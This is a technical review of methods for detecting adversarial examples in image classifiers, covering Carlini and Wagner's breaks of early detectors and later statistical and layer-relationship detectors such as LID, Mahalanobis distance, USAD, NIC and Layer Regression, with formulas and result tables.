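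Keeping the detector's weights secret helped little. Carlini and Wagner tested this on MNIST with Metzen's detector, which its designers had defended only for CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the classifier but not the detector's weights. Of the adversarial examples that fooled one copy of the detector, 84% also fooled a second copy trained on the other half of the data. Making the examples more confident raised this to 98% but required a 28% larger change. For Grosse's additional class, the attack also transferred 98% of the time, with an average change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for an undefended classifier.

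Combining weak detectors does not help much either. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) ran Gong's, Metzen's and Feinman's density detector together on CIFAR-10 and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. The average change an attacker needed to make to an image rose only from 0.11 to 0.18. They suggest the gain was small because adversarial examples that fool one detector often fool the others, but their results support this only in part. Images made to evade Gong's or Metzen's detector got past Feinman's more than 90% of the time, but Feinman's density estimate was already useless on CIFAR-10. Images made to evade either Gong's or Metzen's detector got past the other about half the time (43% and 51%), and images made to evade Feinman's fooled the other two only about a fifth of the time. The combination probably failed mostly because the attacker could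 evade all three detectors at once.

### A failed attack on dropout

Feinman's dropout detector was the hardest to defeat. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it the way they had attacked Gong's, by combining the classifier and detector into one model, but it still detected 60% of the adversarial examples.

The detector's score is the scatter of the network's output probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude. As a result, no single value of c balanced the goals in the objective, and gradient descent rarely found a good image. Carlini and Wagner replaced the detector's score in the objective with a condition that is easier to optimise. They fixed several random choices of switched-off units and required all the resulting networks to give the wrong label. If all of them agree, the scatter is small and the detector does not flag the image. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

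Even so, attackers had to change images more to get past dropout. On MNIST the average change rose to 3.68, which is nearly visible. Carlini and Wagner call this the largest change that any of the defences required, although they report 3.81 for the density estimate. On CIFAR-10 the average change rose about fivefold to 1.1 but was still invisible. The attacker doesn't know which units the network will switch off, so the altered image has to fool many slightly different networks, which is about as hard as fooling a network the attacker has never seen. Carlini and Wagner consider dropout the only one of the ten defences that they did not completely break, and they named randomisation as the most promising direction for future work.

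### Why MNIST misleads

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector worked on MNIST because the dataset's creators centred each digit in a larger frame, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 PCA patterns consist mostly of these border pixels, and together they account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images. An ordinary attack changes the border pixels slightly, which makes the image's components along these patterns unusually large. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the components along the later patterns unchanged. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images.

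The density estimate also worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner think that it works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the most similar training images, and that such methods were already known to resist attacks on MNIST. They warn that, except for dropout, most defences that made attacks harder on MNIST helped much less on CIFAR-10. They recommend testing every defence on more than one dataset, and they expected CIFAR-10 to become too easy a test as well as defences improved.

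### Recommendations and how researchers followed them

Besides reporting both error rates and using several datasets, Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to test with strong iterative attacks, because most defences that catch FGSM and JSMA fail against stronger attacks. Researchers should also show that an attacker who knows the detector cannot evade it. To test this, they should build an objective that is lowest when the classifier is wrong and the detector does not flag the input, then run a strong attack on that objective. Finally, they should release their code. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten defences because the designers did not release theirs, even when asked.

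*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* adds that attacks should be combined by taking the most successful one for each image and then averaging over images. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on half of the test images, but on different halves. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, while combining them gives 0%, which is the accuracy against an attacker who can try both.

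Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen published defences, most of which had been tested this way, and got past all of them. The original tests often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Other tests optimised an objective that matched success so poorly that even a perfect optimiser would have found images that did not fool the defence. Tramèr and colleagues' own attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

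A failed adaptive attack is therefore hard to interpret, because the detector may be strong or the attacker may have optimised badly. *Learning to Verify* mentions gradient masking, in which a defence makes its gradients useless without becoming harder to fool, and recommends diverse attacks and diagnostic checks to tell the two cases apart.

### From ten failures to a general claim

Carlini and Wagner conclude that adversarial examples are much harder to detect than researchers had recognised, and that no known property separates them from ordinary images. The broader conclusion that detection is hard in general depends on several premises.

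The study's conclusions about each idea assume that it tested a good version of that idea, and this assumption failed for the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test. Carlini and Wagner argued that because even MMD, one of the most powerful tests of its kind, had failed, statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without significant modification. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure and then modified the test. They compared images by the classifier's activations as well as their pixels, tuned the comparison to make differences easier to detect, and corrected for possible dependence between adversarial images. With batches of 500 CIFAR-10 images, their version detected all six attacks they tried better than the existing tests did. The original test had therefore missed a real difference between adversarial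 and clean images.

Gao and colleagues also attacked their own test, and it still detected the altered images, but they attacked a simplified version with fixed settings. They argued that the real test adjusts itself to each new batch and so gives the attacker no fixed target. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) later showed that small changes to a batch can fool six types of group test at once, including one that compares images through a neural network. The attack only had to hide the difference between two sets of data, such as pictures of cats and dogs, without also fooling a classifier. The six did not include Gao's test, but the result makes it less likely that a carefully built group test is safe from an attacker who knows it.

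The argument also assumes that every detector really failed. The evidence for this is strong, because one evasive image is enough to show that evasion is possible, but how much the failure matters depends on the size of the change. The study reports average changes without setting a perturbation budget. If a designer had claimed protection on CIFAR-10 only up to an L2 change of 0.5, many of the successful attacks on dropout would probably have exceeded that limit. Some attackers may also not know about the detector, and Grosse's and Gong's detectors caught at least 98% of such attacks on MNIST.

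The inference also depends on the ten methods representing the ways one could detect an attack. Carlini and Wagner took the earliest papers, which is a fair way to avoid choosing easy targets, but some of the methods are similar. Grosse, Gong and Metzen all trained networks on adversarial examples, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's method and Bhagoji's both depend on PCA of the pixels. The ten failures are therefore fewer than ten independent pieces of evidence. Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen defences add variety, since they chose each to illustrate a different idea, but they say that some of those techniques may still improve robustness and that showing this would take a strong adaptive test.

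Even a perfect sample of the detectors people have built supports only an inductive conclusion about all possible detectors. It gives good reason to distrust a new detector until someone has attacked it competently, but it can't rule out that some detector would survive. Ruling that out would require an argument about the detection problem itself.

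## Statistical models of a network's activations on clean data

The detectors that learned to recognise attacks did worst in Carlini and Wagner's study. The alternative is to flag inputs whose activations depart from a statistical model of clean activations, and researchers have built several such models.

Most of these models are based on the assumption that real images lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Researchers often picture images this way because hardly any combination of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image looks like a truck or a horse. The images of each label occupy their own part of the surface, and an attack supposedly pushes an image off the surface.

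### Density and disagreement

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) argue for that last step in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. Moving an image along the manifold can change what it shows. An adversarial change leaves the content alone, so they infer that it must lead off the manifold. This inference has a gap, because moving along the manifold can also turn a picture of one truck into a picture of another truck. The image could in principle stay on the manifold, still show a truck and get a wrong label.

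Their first score measures how densely training images surround the new one. Suppose the classifier gives the input x the label t. Let X_t be the training images with that label, and let φ(x) be the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output. The score is

K(x) = Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ), summed over all xᵢ in X_t.

A training image at distance σ adds 0.37 to the sum and one at 3σ adds about 0.0001, so only close neighbours count. A σ that is too small leaves gaps in the estimate between training images, and one that is too large smooths out the shape of the data. Feinman and colleagues use the last hidden layer because they expect the manifold to have a simpler shape there than in pixel space.

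They tested the idea by running BIM, the iterative version of FGSM, on a few MNIST digits and computing the density after every step. The density under the correct label fell while the density under the wrong label rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the classifier changed its answer. They expected an attacked image to approach the wrong label's part of the manifold without reaching it. But an attack can go further, and on CIFAR-10 Carlini and Wagner's adversarial images usually had a higher density than the originals.

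Feinman and colleagues knew that density would miss an altered image lying very close to the wrong label's training images, so they added the dropout score. For T = 50 runs with different units switched off, label probabilities ŷ₁ to ŷ₅₀ and their average ȳ, the score is

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ‖ŷᵢ‖² − ‖ȳ‖².

With two labels, if half the runs give (0.9, 0.1) and the other half (0.1, 0.9), U is 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. If every run gives (0.5, 0.5), U is zero, even though the classifier gives both labels the same probability. The score therefore measures disagreement between the runs rather than low confidence. Serban and colleagues note that it also needs a network with dropout layers, which they consider a severe limitation because newer techniques based on batch normalisation do the same job better.

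A logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, combines K and U into one answer. Feinman and colleagues report AUCs between 85% and 93% on several datasets, including 92.6% on MNIST. The two scores need only clean data, but fitting the weights also requires adversarial images made with some attack, so the method is not entirely oblivious to the attack algorithm, although Feinman and colleagues describe it that way.

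### Counting dimensions around an input

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argue that density misses an important property, namely how a point's neighbours are arranged. They construct an example in which a normal point and an adversarial point have the same number of neighbours (50), the same average distance to them (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92). The normal point's neighbours lie roughly along a line, while the adversarial point's neighbours spread out in more directions.

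Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) puts a number on this. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. The rate of growth therefore gives the dimension, m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁), which is 2 for the disc and 3 for the ball. Ma and colleagues replace volume with F(r), the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of x, and let the radius shrink to zero:

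LID(x) = lim r · F′(r) / F(r) as r → 0.

If F(r) grows like r^m near x, this limit is m. In practice, the detector estimates it from the distances r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) ≈ − [ (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹.

With four neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the estimated dimension is about 1.7. With distances of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, it is about 10.5. In a high-dimensional space, most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so neighbours at similar distances indicate a high dimension. For the two points that were indistinguishable by density, the estimates were 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

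Ma and colleagues expect an attack to raise LID because it can change every pixel, and so can move the image in any direction, including the many that lead off the manifold. The altered image then sits near the original label's part of the manifold, but its neighbours probably come from several parts, and together these neighbours span more dimensions than any single part does. In the paper's experiments, the difference in LID grew in deeper layers.

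Searching the whole training set for neighbours takes a lot of computation, so the detector looks for them in a random sample. Samples of 100 images and 20 neighbours were enough. The detector computes LID at each layer of the target classifier and passes the values to a second classifier. This second classifier is trained on clean images, adversarial images, and clean images with random noise of the same size as the attack's changes. The noisy images are labelled as normal so that the classifier learns not to flag an image just because it is distorted. As in Feinman's detector, however, the adversarial images determine how much weight each layer gets.

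### Distance measured against ordinary variation

Density and LID both compare an input with individual training images, which the detector has to store. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Kimin Lee and colleagues reduce the training images to a few averages and one table of variation. For a given layer, they compute the mean activations μ_c of the clean images with each label c, and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how activations vary around these means and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from x to label c is

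d²_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

and the layer's score is the distance to the nearest label.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, with mean (0, 0), variances of 1 and 0.01, and no correlation. The points (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 0.5²/1 = 0.25 and 0.5²/0.01 = 25. The first point is half a standard deviation from the mean, which is common on clean inputs, while the second is five standard deviations away, a distance the second activation hardly ever reaches on clean inputs.

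If clean activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the distance also gives the probability that a clean input lies at least that far out. In two dimensions, the share of clean inputs with a squared distance above d² is e^(−d²/2). About 88% of clean inputs would have a larger distance than (0.5, 0), and about four in a million would have a larger distance than (0, 0.5). Flagging inputs with a squared distance above 5.99 would give a false positive rate of 5%.

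The covariance matrix also helps detect values that are normal separately but unusual together. For example, two activations with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 usually rise and fall together. The squared distance of (1, 1) is then about 1.05, while that of (1, −1) is 20, although each value in both pairs is one standard deviation from its mean.

Lee and colleagues chose Gaussians for a theoretical reason. If each label's activations follow a Gaussian distribution and all labels share a covariance matrix, the probability of each label given the activations has exactly the form that an ordinary classifier's output layer computes. Many other distributions produce the same label probabilities, so one has to check whether each network's activations are close enough to Gaussian. Researchers have since applied the Mahalanobis distance to vision transformers as well as convolutional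 networks. The distance is a smooth function of the input, so an attacker can reduce it with gradient steps, as a direct attack on a Mahalanobis score did in 2026.

Lee and colleagues measure the distance at several layers and take a weighted sum, S(x) = Σ α_ℓ · M_ℓ(x), where M_ℓ is the score of layer ℓ and α_ℓ its weight. They set the weights by training a logistic regression on clean and adversarial images. To simulate unseen attacks, they also fitted the weights with FGSM as the only attack and tested the detector on other attacks.

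### Neighbours that agree on a label

Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel's *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) needs no adversarial examples at all. At every layer, the method finds the k training images whose activations are closest to those of the input and looks up their labels. For each possible label j, it counts the neighbours that disagree, over all layers:

α(x, j) = Σ_ℓ (number of neighbours at layer ℓ whose label is not j).

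It then compares this count with the counts for a calibration set, clean images that were not used for training. For each calibration image, the method counts the neighbours whose labels differ from the image's correct label. The score p_j(x) is the share of calibration images with a count of at least α(x, j). The method outputs the label with the highest p_j, and this value is the credibility of the prediction.

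For example, suppose the method uses 75 neighbours in each of ten layers, 750 in total. If 600 of them are ships, α for "ship" is 150. If only 30 of 1,000 calibration images had 150 or more neighbours with a different label, the credibility of "ship" is 3%. A detector that rejects every answer with a credibility below 5% will reject at most about 5% of clean inputs, provided they resemble the calibration images. Every layer counts equally, so there are no weights to fit. If an attack changes the label only near the output, the neighbours in earlier layers still have the correct label, so credibility drops.

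### What happens when the attack is missing from training

Feinman's detector, LID and the Mahalanobis detector are hybrids that describe clean activations without using attacks, but use adversarial examples to learn how to combine those descriptions. If FGSM raised LID mainly in early layers and another attack raised it mainly in late layers, a logistic regression fitted on FGSM examples would give the late layers little weight. The detector could then miss the second attack even though that attack produced abnormal LID values.

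The Latent Neighborhood Graph (LNG), which Ahmed Abusnaina and colleagues published in 2021, relies more heavily on attacks. It picks reference images near the input, some clean and some adversarial, and connects them into a graph. A neural network then learns to decide from the graph whether the input is adversarial.

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these detectors with and without the tested attack among the training attacks. The table shows AUCs in per cent. The classifiers are a DenseNet-121 for ImageNet and a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10, and the budget is 0.05 for FGSM and 0.02 for PGD.

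| Dataset | Attack | LID, attack in training | LID, attack not in training | LNG, attack in training | LNG, attack not in training | Deep k-Nearest Neighbours, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | FGSM | 99.24 | 90.32 | 99.53 | 96.85 | 89.16 |
| ImageNet | PGD | 98.09 | 52.56 | 98.42 | 89.61 | 78.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 73.61 | 71.08 | 99.88 | 98.51 | 61.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 67.98 | 61.33 | 91.39 | 63.14 | 51.22 |
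| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 56.33 | 55.56 | 84.03 | 58.47 | 52.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | Square | 85.94 | 66.18 | 98.82 | 94.71 | 59.46 |

On ImageNet, LID detects PGD almost perfectly when PGD is among the training attacks, but is close to chance when it is not. Leaving PGD out of training lowers the LNG's score by only about nine points, from 98.42% to 89.61%. On CIFAR-10, the LNG loses 28 points on PGD, while LID loses about seven, mostly because its score was already low. Neither detector is consistently more dependable, so results from a single dataset would have been misleading.

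Training on an attack doesn't always help LID detect it. Even when Carlini and Wagner's attack was among the training attacks, LID's AUC on it was 58.83% on ImageNet and 55.68% on CIFAR-10. LID probably doesn't separate clean from adversarial examples well at any layer in these cases, and weighting the layers better can't make up for that.

The AUC of Deep k-Nearest Neighbours is the same in both conditions, as expected for a detector that never uses adversarial examples. (Yun and colleagues list it among the methods that need adversarial data, which their own results seem to contradict.) But its AUC is mostly lower than that of the other detectors, and on CIFAR-10 it is close to chance for PGD and AutoAttack. Learning only from clean data protects a detector from this kind of drop, but doesn't ensure that it separates adversarial from clean inputs well.

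These figures come from a team promoting its own detector, and the designers of LID or the LNG might have got better results from theirs. Yun and colleagues don't make clear whether they ran every older detector themselves or copied some results. Only the LNG's figures lack a spread over repeated runs, which suggests that at least those were copied. The comparison also leaves out the Mahalanobis detector.

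### How LID was defeated

Ma and colleagues presented their detector as a proof of concept and left strong attacks, including high-confidence ones, to future work. They did test one adaptive attack, which added a penalty for high LID to Carlini and Wagner's objective, and the detector withstood it. Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner investigated why the attack failed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

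They found that the penalty was hard to optimise. LID depends on which training images are the nearest neighbours, and this set changes as the image moves. The gradient shows how to adjust the distances to the current neighbours, but not how to move the image to where it would have more favourable ones. Images made this way either failed to fool the classifier or still triggered the detector. The adaptive attack's failure therefore had little to do with whether LID separates adversarial from clean images.

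Athalye and colleagues then dropped the penalty, ignored the detector, and only raised the confidence setting κ of the ordinary attack. They tested this on Ma's detector, which was trained on Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, and on a copy they trained on FGSM. With no pixel changed by more than 0.015, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the adversarial images as clean. It also passed 98% of unaltered images, so it could hardly tell the two groups apart.

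A gap in the original explanation could account for this result. Ma and colleagues reason that an adversarial image will have neighbours from several parts of the manifold, because if most of them came from the original label's part, the image would probably not fool the classifier. They don't consider that most neighbours could come from the wrong label's part. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image between two labels, where the neighbours are mixed and LID is high. An attack that continues can move the activations deep into the wrong label's part, where the neighbours are uniform again and LID may be as low as for a clean image. High LID would then be a trace of attacks that stop early. Athalye and colleagues also ask whether high LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks.

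Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, independently reached a similar conclusion, also using attacks that ignored the detector. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, LID's performance depended strongly on the attack's confidence setting. LID was also ineffective on adversarial images made using a different network, so an attacker could defeat it without knowing about the detector or having access to the classifier.

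### Testing images in groups

*USAD*, a method from June 2026, also models clean activations but gives one answer for a whole batch of images, as Grosse's test did. It uses the activations just before the classifier's output and compares a suspect batch Y with a set X of clean reference images. Its first statistic, the variance discrepancy, is

VD = ( V(X) − V(Y) )², with V(Z) = mean ℓ(z, z) − mean ℓ(z, z′),

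where ℓ is a kernel that compares two images' activations, and z and z′ are different members of the same set. With the Gaussian kernel that USAD uses, ℓ(z, z) is always 1, so V is one minus the average similarity within the set. Unlike Grosse's MMD, the variance discrepancy never compares members of one set with members of the other. It responds when one set is more spread out than the other, even if both have the same centre.

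The other statistic measures how the activations react to noise. USAD makes 200 copies of each image, adds slight random noise to each copy, and computes a covariance matrix of the resulting activations. It then uses MMD to compare the matrices of the clean images with those of the suspect ones. The idea is that adversarial images tend to lie close to a boundary between labels, where activations should be less stable.

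USAD combines the two statistics into T = tᵀ S⁻¹ t, where t is the pair of values and S is their covariance, estimated by repeatedly comparing two groups of clean images. T is similar in form to a squared Mahalanobis distance. USAD avoids the weakness of the hybrids because the weight of each statistic depends only on clean images. To set the threshold, USAD randomly splits the pooled images 100 times, as a tester can do for MMD, and takes the value of T that only 5% of the splits exceed. A clean batch therefore triggers an alarm at most about 5% of the time, if the reference images are representative.

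Against PGD with a budget of 4/255 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, USAD detected every batch of ten adversarial images, whereas Gao's improved MMD test detected 29%. At 1/255, even with batches of 50, USAD detected only 22% to 81% of batches, depending on the attack.

In an adaptive test, the attacker maximised the classifier's loss minus the detector's statistic. With batches of ten, the detection rate of the variance discrepancy alone fell from 100% to 19%. The noise statistic fell less, from 49% to 39%, and the combination still detected 82%. With batches of 30 or more, the combination detected 100%. But the attack used fixed weights for the loss and the statistic instead of searching for the best balance, and the paper's iterative attacks used only five steps.

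A second, more informative adaptive test used an attack like Carlini and Wagner's, with 200 steps per image and a term for evading the detector. USAD caught 44.8% of batches of 50. PFD, a recent detector that judges each image separately, caught no adversarial images of the same kind. Testing in groups probably makes evasion harder, but USAD's detection rate here is less than half its rate against the weaker attack, and the 200-step attack also used fixed weights.

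USAD detects attacks much less often when a smaller share of the batch is adversarial. With a budget of 8/255 and a batch of 50, it raised an alarm 65% of the time when 10% of the images were adversarial, and 15% of the time when 5% were. Enlarging the batch to 1,000 raised these rates to 96% and 40%. When 1% were adversarial, the rate was about 7%, hardly above the false alarm rate. According to the paper's analysis, the signal shrinks in proportion to the adversarial share η, and detection depends on N·η², where N = nm/(n + m) for n reference images and m suspect ones. Halving the adversarial share therefore requires four times the N to keep the same detection rate. But N can never exceed n, so with 100 reference images, going from 50 to 1,000 suspect images raises N only from 33 to 91. If one input in 10,000 were adversarial, the test would be useless unless the attacker's inputs arrived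 close together.

The test also reacts to harmless changes in the data. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of clean pictures with the same ten labels as CIFAR-10. The noise statistic flagged 7.8% of CIFAR-10.1 batches and the variance discrepancy flagged 9.8%, instead of the intended 5%. Both statistics were still much higher on PGD batches, so a designer who had samples of the new pictures could raise the threshold and lose almost no detections. An alarm also doesn't identify the altered pictures. Images can be ranked for inspection by how much each contributes to a statistic, but the guarantee on false alarms covers only the batch.

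USAD also did well when the adversarial images were made against a different network from the one whose activations it used. These tests used the activations of a ResNet-18 and images made against two wide ResNets (WRN-28 and WRN-70) and a Swin transformer. With a perturbation budget of 4/255 and batches of 50 adversarial images, USAD detected every batch for all five attacks. Gao's test detected 99.5% of the AutoAttack batches made against the ResNet-18 itself, but only 37% to 40% of those made against the other three networks. However, Gao's test detected 83% of PGD batches in one of the paper's experiments and 56% in another with the same network, budget and batch size, so the exact size of USAD's advantage over it is uncertain.

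How well USAD works depends on the network whose activations it uses. With ResNet-18's activations, it detected every BIM batch made to attack WRN-28, but with WRN-28's own activations it detected 86%. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, it detected every batch, even at a budget of 1/255. USAD has no trained parts, so moving it to a new network requires only a set of clean activations from that network.

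## Rules that should hold between a network's layers

Density, LID and the Mahalanobis distance all measure how unusual an input's activations are within a layer. Detectors that apply these measures to several layers mostly add up the separate scores. Another group of detectors learns from clean data how activations in different layers are normally related, and flags inputs whose activations do not fit these relationships.

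Suppose an early layer has a single activation a and a deep layer has a single activation b. On clean images, both vary between −1 and 1, and b is always within 0.1 of a. An image with a = 0.8 and b = −0.8 has an ordinary value in each layer, so a detector that models the layers separately does not flag it. A detector that has learned to predict b ≈ a measures an error of 1.6, sixteen times the largest error on clean images.

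An attack can break such a rule only if the rule simplifies the network's own calculation. Each layer computes its activations from those of earlier layers in the same way for every input, so a detector that copied this calculation exactly would predict b perfectly for adversarial images too and would never raise an alarm. The simplified rule has to give nearly the right answer on clean images but lack the sensitivities that attacks exploit. The detectors below differ mainly in how they simplify the calculation.

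### Neural-network Invariant Checking

In software engineering, an invariant is a condition that holds whenever a program runs correctly. *NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019, a different team from the one behind LID) applied this idea to neural networks. Its detector was meant to work without a list of possible attacks and to catch both slight changes to the whole picture and changes to one or a few regions, such as a sticker on a road sign.

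NIC learns two kinds of invariant from clean images. One kind, the value invariant, describes the activations of a single layer. NIC records these activations on clean images and uses them to fit a one-class classifier. This type of model learns a boundary around one kind of example without needing any others. A new image breaks the invariant if its activations fall outside the boundary.

A provenance invariant describes how two neighbouring layers relate. A layer can have many thousands of activations, which makes them awkward to compare directly, so NIC cuts the classifier off after each of the two layers, attaches a new output layer with the same labels, and trains only this output layer on clean images. Each shortened network then predicts the label using only the layers up to that point. With ten labels, the two layers give 20 probabilities, and a one-class classifier learns which combinations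 occur on clean images.

For example, a clean picture of a ship might get a probability of 0.7 for "ship" at one layer and 0.8 at the next. An attacked picture might get 0.7 for "ship" at the first layer and 0.9 for "airplane" at the next. Neither result is strange by itself, since clean pictures of airplanes often get 0.9 for "airplane". But the label for a clean picture rarely changes so sharply between neighbouring layers.

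NIC uses both kinds of rule because an attack may break only one. Activations can leave their usual range and still indicate the usual labels, or the labels they indicate can change abruptly from one layer to the next while the activations stay in range. NIC combines the results from all layers into one decision.

Reducing a layer to ten probabilities makes it easy to compare with its neighbour, but it hides any change that does not affect those probabilities. The reduction probably works least well in early layers. An output layer attached there has only simple features to use, so its predictions will vary a lot on clean images, and the variation caused by an attack can go unnoticed. The method also needs many models. A 20-layer network needs 39 one-class classifiers, one for each of its 20 value invariants and 19 provenance invariants.

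### An autoencoder for every layer

An autoencoder has an encoder, which condenses its input into a shorter list of numbers, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the input from that list. An autoencoder trained only on clean data should rebuild clean data well and other data less well. In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020), Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each of several layers, using the activations that clean inputs produce there.

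For a layer with activations z, encoder E and decoder D, they compute two numbers:

reconstruction error = ‖z − D(E(z))‖², latent norm = ‖E(z)‖.

They chose a type of autoencoder whose training also pushes the condensed lists of clean data towards a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. If clean activations lie on a manifold, the reconstruction error measures how far an input is from the manifold, and the norm of its condensed list measures how far it is from the centre along the manifold. In their tests the reconstruction error was much more useful, which they take as evidence that attacks mainly push activations off the manifold.

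They also found that FGSM images were already abnormal in early layers, while images from DeepFool, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack stayed within the normal range for several layers and became abnormal only near the end. Wójcik and colleagues explain the late divergence by the way a change to the image grows as it passes through the network. If each of four blocks of layers can triple the size of a change, it can grow up to 81-fold by the end, and attacks search for the directions in which it grows fastest.

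Each autoencoder models only its own layer, so this detector checks the layers separately and then combines the results in a final classifier. Wójcik and colleagues tried two versions of that classifier. The first is a support vector machine, an ordinary two-class classifier, trained on clean, noisy and adversarial images from a tenth of the test set. The second is an Isolation Forest, which trains only on clean images. It splits the data at random and treats a point as abnormal if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. Its only inputs are the errors and norms from all the layers. It could in principle detect an unusual combination of errors, but it has no explicit model of how one layer's activations should follow from another's.

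The table shows AUCs in per cent on CIFAR-10 for two target classifiers.

| Attack | DenseNet, trained on the attack | DenseNet, clean data only | ResNet-34, trained on the attack | ResNet-34, clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100.00 | 78.38 | 99.98 | 97.24 |
| BIM | 99.99 | 97.51 | 99.61 | 94.93 |
| DeepFool | 91.36 | 65.31 | 86.41 | 78.19 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 97.75 | 68.15 | 95.01 | 74.29 |
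| PGD | 99.61 | 94.20 | 97.39 | 77.25 |

The version trained on the attack did better than the Mahalanobis detector in 26 of 30 comparisons across three datasets and two networks. All four exceptions were on the ResNet, three of them with DeepFool. But the version trained only on clean data had an AUC of 62% to 90% for DeepFool and for Carlini and Wagner's attack, depending on the dataset and network. Both attacks look for small changes to the input, so the activations they produce probably differ less from clean ones.

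The clean-data version detected PGD well on the DenseNet but poorly on the ResNet, and the opposite was true of FGSM. The method and data were the same for both networks, so the difference must come from the networks' activations and how well the autoencoders modelled them.

### Predicting deep activations from early ones

Layer Regression learns an explicit rule between layers. Furkan Mumcu and Yasin Yilmaz presented it in two papers, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, and Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*. It has four steps:

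1. Pick a few layers of the target classifier and keep a slice of each one's activations, for example the middle 60%.
2. Join the slices into one vector v(x).
3. Train a small neural network m, with two hidden layers, to predict from v(x) the classifier's feature vector a₍ₙ₋₁₎(x), the activations just before the output. Use only clean images.
4. Score a new input by the mean squared error between m(v(x)) and a₍ₙ₋₁₎(x), and flag it if the error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on clean images.

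The argument for the method starts from what attacks have in common. They keep the change to the input small and make the change in the output as large as possible. Let a₁(x) be the output of the first of n layers and aₙ(x) that of the last. Mumcu and Yilmaz conclude that

d₁ = ‖a₁(x′) − a₁(x)‖∞ < dₙ = ‖aₙ(x′) − aₙ(x)‖∞.

They called this a theorem in 2024 and a conjecture in 2025. "Conjecture" is the right name, because the inequality can fail. In many image classifiers, each unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one unchanged. Multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 1,000 and dividing the next layer's weights by 1,000 leaves such a network's answers unchanged but multiplies d₁ by 1,000. dₙ cannot exceed 1, because the last layer outputs probabilities.

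The conjecture is more plausible for relative changes, because rescaling does not affect them. Mumcu and Yilmaz tested this version by attacking a ResNet-50 with PGD on ImageNet images and dividing the change in each layer's activations by the combined size of the clean and altered activations. The relative change was larger near the end of the network than at the first layer.

Mumcu and Yilmaz assume that the predictor f, which maps early activations to deep ones, is stable, meaning that a small change in its input changes its prediction only a little. The attack barely changes the early activations, so the prediction stays close to the one for the clean image. But the real deep activations change a lot, so the prediction error grows.

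The triangle inequality shows when this works. Let d be the distance by which the attack moves the deep activations, δ the distance by which it moves the prediction, and e the predictor's error on the clean image. The error on the adversarial image is at least d − δ − e, so it is certain to exceed the clean error if

d > δ + 2e.

If d is 10, δ is 2 and e is 1, the adversarial error is at least 7. If e is 5 instead, the adversarial error is only certain to be at least 3, so the argument no longer shows that it is larger than the clean error.

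A designer therefore needs both a small e and a small δ, but they call for different layers. If the predictor starts from the first layer, the attack has hardly changed its input, but the predictor has to approximate almost the whole network, so its clean error is large. If it starts just before the target layer, its task is easy, but the attack has already changed its input, and the prediction shifts with it.

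In an experiment with DeiT, a vision transformer, on CIFAR-100 (small pictures with 100 labels), detection depended on which layers the predictor started from. With PGD, the AUC was 0.697 when the predictor started from the first attention layer, 0.567 from the last, 0.867 from layers 5, 6 and 7 together, and 0.751 from layers 8, 13 and 17. The order was nearly the same with PIF, an iterative attack that works on patches of the image, and layers 5 to 7 reached 0.972.

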